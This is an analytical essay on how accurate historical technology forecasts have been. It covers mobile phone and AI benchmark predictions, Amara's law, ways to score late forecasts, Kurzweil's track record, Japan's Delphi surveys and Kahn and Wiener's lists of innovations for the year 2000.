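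The best source for this forecast is "Cutting the Cord", an October 1999 article in *The Economist* that cites no document or witness. Later accounts differ on what the number meant. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* applies it to subscribers in the United States, where the actual figure was 109 million. The newsletter So What?, like *The Economist*, applies it to the whole world, which already had about 315 million subscribers at the end of 1998, according to *Powerful Global Players to Dominate New Millennium* (Gregson, 1999). The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of either about 120 or several hundred, depending on the version.

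AT&T's reasons are doubtful too. The antitrust settlement that broke up the company in 1984 gave its cellular business to the regional telephone companies, so AT&T did not leave the business simply because a consultant advised it to. It returned in 1994 by buying McCaw Cellular for more than $11 billion. The story is too weak to support any precise claim about McKinsey.

There is better evidence that people in the industry thought this way. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* reports that Motorola, which was developing the phones, forecast a total of 207,399 phones for ten large American markets in 2000. It is unclear exactly what that total measures. If it means phones in use, and those markets held about a quarter of the population, the national figure would be around 830,000. That is close to McKinsey's supposed 900,000, which makes the story more believable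 as a forecast for the United States.

A mobile phone cost $2,500 in 1984, or about $8,000 in today's money, and a truly portable one cost $4,000, according to Fortune's *Mobile phones* (1984). At those prices, a market of a million was a sensible guess. The forecasters erred much as the IEA did, by judging the future market by a product whose price was about to fall. American cellular companies had over 25 million subscribers after ten years, according to Vanston and Rogers.

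### What the 1937 committee left out

A forecaster can also underestimate a change by not mentioning it. In June 1937 the National Resources Committee, a planning body in President Roosevelt's administration, published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a study led by the sociologist William Ogburn. The committee named 13 inventions likely to have large social effects: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the automobile trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft that could take off and land steeply, and growing crops in trays of liquid.

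About eight of the 13 items on the list were commonplace in the United States within thirty years, and fax machines followed in the 1980s. But the committee is better known for what it missed, including nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, the jet engine and the computer.

Not all of these omissions were mistakes, since nuclear fission was not discovered until December 1938 and the British kept their radar work secret. But Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, and Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in 1930 and first ran one in April 1937. The committee had reasoned that an invention usually takes about thirty years to come into wide use, so officials could foresee changes by studying existing inventions. Wartime development was much faster, and fission went from discovery to a bomb in less than seven years.

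None of the omissions would lower the committee's hit rate, so a list can be mostly right and still leave its readers unprepared for the largest changes of the next decade.

### Forecasts of AI test scores

Forecasts of progress in AI are a better test than either of these stories because the forecasters wrote down numbers in advance. Many of the forecasts concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems.

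In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, organised a contest for professional forecasters. One question was about MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. A Google system solved about 50%. In a second contest, for 2023, the forecasts were again too low, though Steinhardt's own were about right.

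In 2022 a larger tournament brought together 169 people, including experts in fields such as AI and climate and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have answers. On four questions about AI performance, experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to one of these outcomes, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses should probably count as fewer than four separate errors, because the same advance, larger and better-trained language models, led to all four outcomes.

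In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another expert panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The margin is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to two correct answers, and the model got five.

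In April and May 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that an AI system would by the end of the year complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from a record of 1.5 hours. While the survey was still open, a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

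### Test scores and practical effects

Other AI forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a prize tournament of 111 questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but they underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are good indicators of AI progress, since one tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

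Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 were unusually confident in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median of their 421 forecasts was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

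The contrast is sharpest in biology, where forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would do on a test but overestimated how well novices using them would do in the lab. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters when AI systems would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median answer was after 2030, but the researchers found that existing systems already had. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI systems and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2%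 did, compared with 6.6% of the other group. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

These were different forecasters answering different questions, and the trial tested systems from mid-2025. Still, doing well on a written test is a narrower achievement than helping a beginner keep cells alive for eight weeks, and people who hear about the test results may overestimate how much the systems can help a beginner in the lab.

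### Hydrogen, carbon capture and driverless cars

Governments have also expected far too much of new technologies other than nuclear power. In 2020 the European Commission aimed to have at least 6 GW of electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water and electricity, running on renewable power in the EU by 2024, but the EU had less than half a gigawatt by then. Japan's government planned for 40,000 hydrogen-powered vehicles by 2020 and got about a tenth of that. The IEA's 2009 roadmap for capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground included 100 large projects by 2020, but there were 26. In November 2017 Philip Hammond, the British finance minister, said he wanted fully driverless cars on the country's roads by 2021. No paying passenger in Britain rode in one that year, though a company in Phoenix, Arizona, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020.

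Most of these numbers were targets, and they probably ran high because governments have a reason to set ambitious targets. Scenarios limited to announced policies tend to run low. The IEA erred in both directions, with solar projections that were far too low and a carbon capture roadmap that was nearly four times too high. The agency's purpose seems to have mattered more than any general caution about new technology.

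But targets can't explain the whole pattern, because the participants in the 2022 tournament had no programme to promote. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to be removing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Both groups underestimated AI in the same tournament, so a general tendency to be cautious or bold can't account for both errors.

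### Which technologies surprise forecasters

Forecasts can underestimate or overestimate change, and the type of technology seems to affect which. Factories make small products such as solar panels and phones in enormous numbers. The 664 GW of solar installed in 2025 amounts to more than a billion panels, and manufacturers could learn something from every batch. A carbon capture plant or a reactor is a large project that engineers partly redesign for each site, so there are few chances to learn. Meng and her colleagues' model-based forecasts of 2030 costs were lower than the experts' for the more modular technologies and higher for the less modular ones.

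Size can't be the whole explanation. Electrolysers are modular too, but few customers want their hydrogen without a subsidy because it costs several times as much as hydrogen from natural gas and does the same job. Solar power was also expensive once, and governments in Germany, China and elsewhere subsidised it until it could compete. Forecasting solar in 2002 therefore required forecasting twenty years of politics, and the nuclear planners got politics wrong.

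Driverless cars are a different kind of exception. Copying their software costs almost nothing, but a car that drives correctly 99% of the time still needs a human at the wheel. On a test, an AI system gets credit for each correct answer even if it misses half the questions. Forecasters may underestimate progress on measures that reward partial success and overestimate it on uses that tolerate few mistakes.

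These explanations fit the cases, but explanations like these are easy to find in hindsight. A fair test would sort several dozen technologies by size, subsidy and tolerance for error before looking up the forecasts. Until someone does that, it will be hard to predict whether the next official error will be an overestimate or an underestimate.

Solar capacity in 2024 was about twelve times what the IEA had projected in 2010, while nuclear capacity in 2000 was a tenth of what the International Atomic Energy Agency had projected in 1975. A tenfold difference from the official forecast is therefore, on its own, only weak evidence against a new forecast, and it is no evidence in the new forecast's favour.

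## Forecasts right about direction and wrong about the date

Some people think strange forecasts tend to be right about where technology is going but wrong about how fast it will get there. They often cite Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. It holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run.

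### Where the law came from

Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates Amara's wording to 1978. The forecaster Paul Saffo, who began working for Amara in 1984, guessed that the first instance was buried in some report from the 1960s or 1970s. His note, which Ridley reprints in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, adds that other people named the law and that Amara was uncomfortable with the name. The name was in use by June 2001, when a member of the institute wrote to correct a newsletter that had credited the remark to Saffo. The member acknowledged that colleagues disagreed about the exact wording, in a correction that Atkins (2001) reposted in *Amara's law*.

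Earlier, in *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider wrote that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. This is the earliest firm source for anything close to Amara's wording, but Licklider called it "a modern maxim", so he did not claim it as his own. Bill Gates published a version in 1996 that contrasts two years with ten, according to WIST (2023).

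These versions of the law disagree about when the long run begins. Licklider says it has begun by year five, while Ridley thinks people expect too much of an innovation for the first ten years. Whether a forecast for seven years ahead turned out too high or too low, one version of the law would explain it.

### How both errors can arise

Suppose forecasters expect a technology to grow by 5 units a year. In fact it starts at 1 unit and doubles every three years.

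| Year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 15 | 75 | 32 |
| 20 | 100 | 102 |
| 25 | 125 | 323 |
| 30 | 150 | 1,024 |

The gap is widest around year 13, when the forecast is 65 and the technology has reached only 20. Someone who judges the forecast then will probably call it hype. The technology catches up with the forecast near year 20, and by year 30 the forecast is too low by a factor of almost seven.

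Ridley reckons that forecasts come out about right after 15 years, but the timing depends on how fast the technology doubles. If it doubled every two years, the lines would cross just before year 12, and if every five years, near year 38. His own examples don't fit 15 years either. He says that William Gibson's 1984 vision of a world of linked computers looked overrated 15 years later, and that electric motors were ready by 1885 but transformed factories only in the early decades of the 20th century.

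In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein argues that growth starts slowly because engineers see what a product can do, but customers have to fit it into their budgets, training and existing equipment. The MP3 format, for example, made music files small enough to send over the internet, but record companies had no licences or payment systems for selling them that way. Thousands of firms experimented over the next two decades until streaming services reorganised the industry. Greenstein argues that nobody could have foreseen this result because it depended on many separate decisions. He describes the slow start as a delay rather than a failure.

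Psychology may also contribute. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which people expected a software team to work more efficiently over 20 hours than over 100. This resembles the first half of Amara's law, but the participants overestimated the team's productivity in general. A week of programming is also a poor model for thirty years of technological change.

Amara's law assumes that a technology will have a large long-run effect, and people illustrate it with electricity, steam and the internet, which all had one. The technology in the table reaches 16 units by year 12. Another technology could follow the same path to 16 units and then stop, as supersonic airliners did after a few sales, and nobody could tell the two apart from the figures up to year 12. Someone who cites the law to defend a disappointing technology is assuming that it will eventually have a large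 effect.

Amara's law says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, but it doesn't always hold, even for successful technologies. The International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power in its forecasts for one or two years ahead as well as for twenty.

### Four ways to score a late forecast

Strict scoring gives a forecast credit only if the event happens by the forecast date. A grace period extends that deadline, in the table below by doubling the time allowed. Direction-only scoring gives credit no matter when the event happens. The lag ratio is the time the event took divided by the time the forecaster allowed.

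| Forecast | Allowed | Took | Strict date | Grace period | Direction only | Lag ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force officers, 1953: something reaches orbital speed | 4 years | 4 years | Right | Right | Right | 1 |
| NASA, 1972: the Space Shuttle reaches orbit | 6 years | 9 years | Wrong | Right | Right | 1.5 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer becomes chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 4 |
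| NASA, 1969: a base on the Moon | 7 years | 57 years so far | Wrong | Wrong | Undecided | Over 8 |
| International Energy Agency, 2010: 180 GW of solar | 14 years | Under 5 years | Right | Right | Right | About a third |
| Strauss, 1954: electricity too cheap to meter | No date | 72 years so far | No verdict | No verdict | Undecided | None |

Each scoring rule misses some differences in accuracy. Strict scoring marks the solar projection right, although it was about twelve times too low. The lag ratio catches this error because it also measures how early an event came. Direction-only scoring gives Simon full marks for his chess forecast, but it would give the same marks to Ray Kurzweil's clearly better one. Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the champion in 1998, a year later than it did.

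A grace period makes more sense if it depends on how much time the forecaster allowed. An event that comes two years late has a lag ratio of 3 if she allowed one year, but only 1.1 if she allowed twenty.

Nobody can calculate a lag ratio until the event happens, so an average leaves out every forecast that hasn't come true. Suppose ten forecasters each allow ten years. Four of the events happen, after 10, 15, 20 and 40 years, and the other six haven't happened after 60. The four known lag ratios average about 2.1, which suggests that forecasters are right but should double the time they allow. But the other six events have already gone six times the allowed period without happening, and may never happen. Any rule for correcting late forecasts will have this bias if it is based only on forecasts that eventually came true.

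### Delay as evidence

Scoring a forecast only on direction ignores its deadline, so the forecast can be right or undecided, but the passage of time can never make it wrong. The unmetered electricity that Lewis Strauss forecast could still arrive in 2150. G. Harry Stine's forecast of near-infinite speeds by 1982 also stays undecided unless the scorer rules it out on physical grounds. A looser rule that credits any movement in the forecast direction would mark Stine right, because the speed record for crewed vehicles kept rising until 1969.

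Each year that passes without a predicted event is evidence that it will never happen, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose someone in 1957 thought there was a 50% chance that a computer would ever beat the chess champion and, if one was going to, a 5% chance of it happening in each year that it hadn't happened yet. The chance of seeing no such computer in the first ten years is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, if one is coming, and 100% if none is. Her odds fall from 1:1 to 0.6:1, so her confidence falls from 50% to about 37%. After 20 years without success it is 26%, and after 40 years 11%.

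The surer a forecaster was about the date, the faster confidence should fall as time passes without success. Simon spoke as if success within ten years was very likely. If a champion computer had a 20% chance of arriving each year, it had an 89% chance of arriving within ten. Someone who accepted that figure and began with 50% confidence should have been down to about 10% by the end of 1967. Confidence in a forecast of "some time in the next century" should fall very little in ten years, but such a forecast is also less informative.

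Progress toward a predicted event is evidence too, along with the time that has passed. In 1983 a program called Belle earned a master's rating in chess. By then the calculation with a 5% yearly chance gives a 21% probability that a champion program was coming. If a master-level program was five times as likely to appear in a world where one was coming, the odds rise fivefold and the probability returns to about 57%. The five is a guess, but progress can restore confidence in any forecast that is running late. People had much better reason to keep believing in chess computers, which improved steadily, than in passenger travel through vacuum tubes, which hardly progressed for decades.

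### Ray Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil has published more predictions with specific dates than almost any other futurist, and people who have scored them disagree widely about how accurate they were. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019.

| Scorer | Predictions | Right or partly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, mostly for 2009 | 86% | 14% |
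| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A separate group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Dan Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% | Not given |

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) gives both sets of marks for the 172 predictions. The volunteers chose among true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. The marks for 2019 come from a follow-up, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 52% of them were "false".

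Kurzweil scored his own 147 predictions, counting 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, his score would fall from 86% to 78%, so leniency about dates explains only 8 points of the gap between his score and everyone else's.

Part of the gap comes from how scorers divide up predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of 50%. A scorer who treated the sentence as a single prediction would mark it false. If every prediction had three parts, each with an independent 60% chance of being right, scoring the parts separately would give about 60%, while requiring all three to be right would give about 22%.

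Readers of Armstrong's results suggested other causes. Kurzweil seems to call something "typical" when other people would call it common. Volunteers may also have marked some predictions false because they hadn't heard of the relevant products. The two volunteer groups differed by 12 points on the same predictions, which gives some idea of how much the score depends on who does the marking.

Luu scored a different list of predictions, which was linked in an article that had repeated the 86% claim, so his 7% is not a second score for the same 147 predictions. He also objects to how Kurzweil rounds numbers. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, when the gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He predicted that the annual gain would exceed one year within ten years. By 2016, 15 years after that forecast, he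 had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

Armstrong's figures deserve the most weight because the volunteers had no stake in the result, they graded predictions from a single book, and Armstrong published the grades. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". That seems fair for the 2009 predictions but generous for the 2019 ones.

If Kurzweil was right about direction and merely early, more of his predictions should come true with time, and some have. One reader noted that by 2020, speech recognition and machine translation had only recently become as good as he had expected. But the carbon nanotube chips he predicted were nowhere near replacing silicon, and phone calls still don't routinely include three-dimensional images that could pass for a person in the room. A few predictions came true and then stopped being true. He expected most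 meetings and teaching to be remote by 2019, for example. The pandemic moved much of both online in 2020, but most of it later moved back.

A proper test would score Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 again in 2029, to see whether he was ten years early, and in 2039, to see whether he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. *The track record of futurists seems fine* suggests that if AI transforms the world this century, Kurzweil will look prescient and "just on the early side". That would be a fair verdict on his central idea, but the specific predictions that failed would still count as failures.

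### Asking panels of experts for dates

A single forecaster's temperament may skew his dates, so researchers have tried asking groups. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. According to Cuhls, a German researcher who studies Japanese foresight, the method was originally meant to assess science and technology, and especially to estimate when particular advances would come.

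Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published an early and influential forecast at the RAND Corporation in 1964, based on questions to panels on six subjects, including scientific breakthroughs, automation and space. The panels' median estimates put automatic translators in the early 1970s and controlled fusion power in the mid-1980s. Translators good enough for everyday use took around fifty years instead of eight, and fusion power has yet to arrive. The panels were roughly right to expect simple, cheap birth control by about 1970, since the contraceptive pill was already spreading.

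Japan provides much better evidence because its government has repeated the exercise about every five years since 1971, according to NISTEP, the national institute that now runs it. In each survey, experts answer questions about hundreds of possible advances over the following thirty years or so. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how many of these advances had happened about twenty years after each of the first five surveys.

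| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970–71) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

On average, 19% of the forecasts were fully realised and about 72% were at least partly realised, so the record looks poor or impressive depending on whether partly realised forecasts count as successes. The partly realised ones seem to support the idea that experts get the direction right, but "partly" can mean anything from a product that is nearly everywhere to a few laboratory trials.

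These figures are only rough scores, because the reviewers checked whether each advance had come about after some twenty years, regardless of the date the panel gave. Some of the unrealised advances were not yet due, which makes the panels look worse than they were, but advances that came late still earned full credit.

The share of fully realised advances fell with every survey. The panels may have moved on to harder or more detailed topics, or progress may have slowed, and the percentages alone don't show which. Reviewers have since re-examined the surveys of the 1990s. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), they looked for published evidence first and sent experts a questionnaire only about advances that the evidence could not settle. That should reduce experts' temptation to favour their own field.

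The repeated rounds change the dates only a little. Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that a second round moved the expected date later by two or three years for about a fifth of the topics and narrowed the spread of dates for about half. Moving the date later helps if first guesses are too optimistic, but two or three years is small compared with an error like Simon's thirty years. The narrower spread could even mislead readers, because experts can move towards the majority without learning anything new about the technology.

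Committees chose the topics in Japan's surveys to help the government plan its research, and most are sensible. The surveys show that respectable forecasts often come partly true within twenty years, but are weak evidence about outlandish ones.

### Who needs the right date

Investors need an accurate date. Suppose a technology eventually returns five times the money put into it. If that takes ten years, as promised, the investor earns about 17% a year. If it takes forty, as with Simon's forecast, she earns about 4% and might have done better with government bonds. She also risks losing her money during the wait. Aviva Investors' *Amara's Law* (2019) describes share prices that rise too far and too fast before they tumble, and notes that some companies don't last until the recovery. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil himself says in his talks that technology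 businesses often fail because of bad timing, not because they can't build the product.

Planners who have to build something are in much the same position. A utility that ordered a reactor for demand expected in 1980 had to pay interest on it whether or not the demand came. For planners preparing for a danger, a forecast that comes true late is much less harmful than one that comes true early. A town floods if its barrier is finished thirty years too late, whereas finishing it thirty years early means paying for thirty years of unnecessary maintenance.

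The date matters least to someone who wants to know what is possible. Simon was right that a computer could beat any human at chess, and the people who laughed at the idea itself were wrong, whatever the year. But this defence would have been no use to someone asking in 1967, before such a computer existed. The only evidence then that the forecast would eventually come true was whatever progress the programmers could show.

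## Scored lists of predictions and how their strangest items fared

Someone citing a single forecast that missed its date can choose one that eventually came true, like Simon's about chess, or one that never did. Scoring a whole list leaves less room for selection, because the scorer has to mark every item, including the dull ones. Several people have scored long lists of old predictions, most of them to find an overall hit rate, but their results also give some evidence on whether the strangest items did worse than the rest.

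### Change, no change and expertise

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so when he wrote. Predictions of change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions that things would stay the same.

This helps the defenders of strange forecasts, since it suggests that people who expected no change had no better record. But a small study can easily miss a real difference. With 100 predictions of each kind, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 19 percentage points. People also seldom publish a prediction of no change unless somebody else has predicted a change. Simon Newcomb's essay on flying machines is a typical example. And a predicted change need not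 be strange. Hardly anyone in 1920 would have found it odd to predict that more Americans would own cars.

Wise also found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. If so, a forecaster's credentials, or lack of them, should have little effect on how believable a strange forecast is.

Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. For example, many people in the early twentieth century correctly expected aeroplanes to improve, but some also expected them to make war impossible.

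### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and his Hudson Institute colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright asked eight people with backgrounds in science and industry to judge the list. Each judge rated every item 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 (a good prediction that had come true), 3 ("not yet"), 4 (wrong) or 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items met that standard.

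This rule favours surprising successes over dull ones. If seven judges give an item a 2 because the prediction came true but was ordinary, and the eighth is doubtful and gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the item fails. If two of those seven had found the prediction remarkable and given it a 1, the average would be 1.875 and the item would pass.

The four items with the best ratings were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. Businesses already had thousands of computers in 1967, and the laser was seven years old. The four with the worst ratings were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. The judges agreed most about items with a plain meaning and least about vague ones,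 such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Hibernation may sound sillier now than it did in 1967, so these extremes may not show that the strange predictions failed and the ordinary ones succeeded. Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow*, a review of the book, called it "relentlessly technical and deliberately undramatic". The review mentioned home computers and electronic prying into the brain among the changes Kahn and Wiener thought probable, without suggesting that either was absurd. No 1967 poll of experts shows which of the hundred items informed people would have doubted.

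Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible person to argue that there was "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. He also considers a more generous reading, in which "a great likelihood" means a chance of 65 to 90%, but even then they should have expected roughly 59 to 86 successes. They did warn that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is difficult to reconcile with a numbered list of very likely innovations.

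The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, wondered why the panel's figure was so low, because he and his colleagues had found about two-thirds of their own forecasts accurate. He graded the hundred items himself, trying to be tough, and decided that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. This was not an independent test, since Hines knew Albright's result before he started, but he had no wish to make his profession look bad, and his 49% was still nearly the same as the panel's figure.

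### Why computing did better

Albright sorted the items into nine fields. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but no more than 50% in any other field, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. If 20 of the hundred items were about computers and communication, about 16 of them came true, but only about 36% of the other 80 did.

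Albright wondered whether Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, had made computing more predictable. A steady trend does help forecasters, who can ask what people would do with a computer a hundred times cheaper and expect someone to build it eventually. No comparable trend existed for hibernation or missile defence.

A forecast based on a real trend can still be wrong. In 1997 the physicist Michio Kaku expected a microprocessor to cost one cent by 2010 and a tenth of a cent by 2020, making chips as cheap as scrap paper. In 1998 the business writer Patrick Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would soon have many of them. He was roughly right about the price, but households didn't want that many lines, and mobile phones soon made even one unnecessary.

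### The less likely and the far-out

Kahn and Wiener followed their hundred innovations with 25 "less likely but important possibilities" and then ten "far-out" ones. These lists allow a fairly direct test of how the stranger predictions fared, because the two sorted the items in 1967, before anyone could know the results.

The table gives this report's own scores for the 25 less likely possibilities. "Partly" means a limited version came into ordinary use after 1967. Laboratory demonstrations and medical trials don't count.

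| Less likely possibility | By 2000 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "True" artificial intelligence | No | Partly |
| Practical use of sustained fusion | No | No |
| Artificial growth of limbs and organs | Partly (skin) | Partly |
| Room-temperature superconductors | No | No |
| Major use of rockets for commercial or private transport | Partly (satellite launches) | Partly |
| Effective drugs or biological treatment for most mental illnesses | Partly | Partly |
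| Almost complete control of marginal changes in heredity | No | Partly (gene editing) |
| Suspended animation for years or centuries | No | No |
| Practical materials near their theoretical limit of strength | No | No |
| Mammals converted to breathe fluid | No | No |
| Direct input into human memory | No | No |
| Mental capacity increased by linking the brain to a computer | No | No |
| Major rejuvenation, or a lifespan of 100 to 150 years | No | No |
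| Chemical or biological control of character or intelligence | No | No |
| Automated highways | No | Partly (driverless cars) |
| Extensive use of moving sidewalks for local transport | No | No |
| Substantial crewed bases on the Moon or planets | No | No |
| Electricity for less than 0.3 mills per kilowatt-hour | No | No |
| Verification of some extrasensory phenomena | No | No |
| Planetary engineering | No | No |
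| Modification of the solar system | No | No |
| Laboratory conception and nurturing of foetuses | Partly (IVF) | Partly |
| A drug equivalent to soma, from *Brave New World* | No | No |
| A technological equivalent of telepathy | No | No |
| Some direct control of individual thought processes | No | Partly (brain stimulation) |

By 2000, four of the 25 had partly happened and none had fully happened. By late 2026, eight had partly happened. Some of these verdicts are debatable. Someone who thinks a text message is close enough to telepathy would add another, and someone who thinks today's AI systems are truly intelligent would count that item as having fully happened.

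The ten far-out possibilities are easier to score, since none has happened, even partly. They were a life expectancy of well over 150 years, almost complete genetic control, major modification of the human species, antigravity, interstellar travel, electricity at a tenth of the price given in the previous list, routine use of extrasensory phenomena, artificial plants and animals, lifetime immunity to practically all diseases, and substantial colonies on the Moon or planets.

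Hines's grades for the first list are the best comparison, because he separated clear successes from close ones.

| Kahn and Wiener's list | Items | Clearly happened by 2000 | Including close or partial successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 100 | 49% | 74% |
| Less likely | 25 | 0% | 16% |
| Far-out | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The stranger lists did much worse. This makes Kahn and Wiener look better than their overall score does, because they could tell which of their ideas were least likely to succeed. But they were still too confident about the 25. They described them as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances of between about 17% and 83%. Even if every item had only a 17% chance, about four should have succeeded, and the probability of none succeeding would be about 1%, assuming the items were independent. If partial successes count, there were four, so their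 lowest odds were about right.

Strangeness may not explain the whole gap. Kahn and Wiener chose the 25 predictions for their importance, so these also tended to be more ambitious. Only two or three involved computing, the field where Kahn and Wiener did best. If the very likely items outside computing had a hit rate of about 36%, that is a fairer comparison, though it is still well above zero. One person scored the shorter lists, knowing what the scores were meant to test. But about half of the 25 would have to be clear successes to match the hit rate of the hundred, and no reasonable grader could find that many.

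The longer, very likely list also had some strange ideas, including artificial moons to light large areas at night and programmed dreams, neither of which exists. It also included pocket phones, as an afterthought to an item about pagers.

Strauss's forecast would have belonged on the shorter lists. An electricity price of 0.3 mills was about a seventieth of what American households paid in 1967. Kahn and Wiener were usually optimistic about technology, but thirteen years after his speech they didn't think power that cheap was very likely.

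### Luu's stricter grades

Dan Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia. Apart from Kurzweil, only two had made enough clear predictions for him to calculate a hit rate. He gave Kaku 3%, based on roughly the first half of the 1997 book *Visions*, and Dixon 10% for *Futurewise* (1998). John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* was too vague to score, though Luu thought its general picture was better than most. Alvin Toffler was also mostly vague, but according to Luu he tended to predict that a trend would continue just as it was about to stop. In 1970, for instance, Toffler encouraged readers to extrapolate from the rise in travel speeds.

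These rates are far below Albright's 45%, partly because Luu marked strictly. If a sentence predicted two things and only one happened, he counted the whole sentence as wrong. He also left out predictions that something "may" happen, since they can't be wrong, and this removed many of Kaku's.

For contrast, Luu looked at some people he remembered as good forecasters, which he acknowledged was a biased way to choose them. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, most of them for the following five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against dramatic claims, reported winning all 23 of his public bets. In 2008, for instance, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. Luu points out that this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's record is evidence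 that strange claims tend to fail over short periods, at least when their supporters are willing to bet on them.

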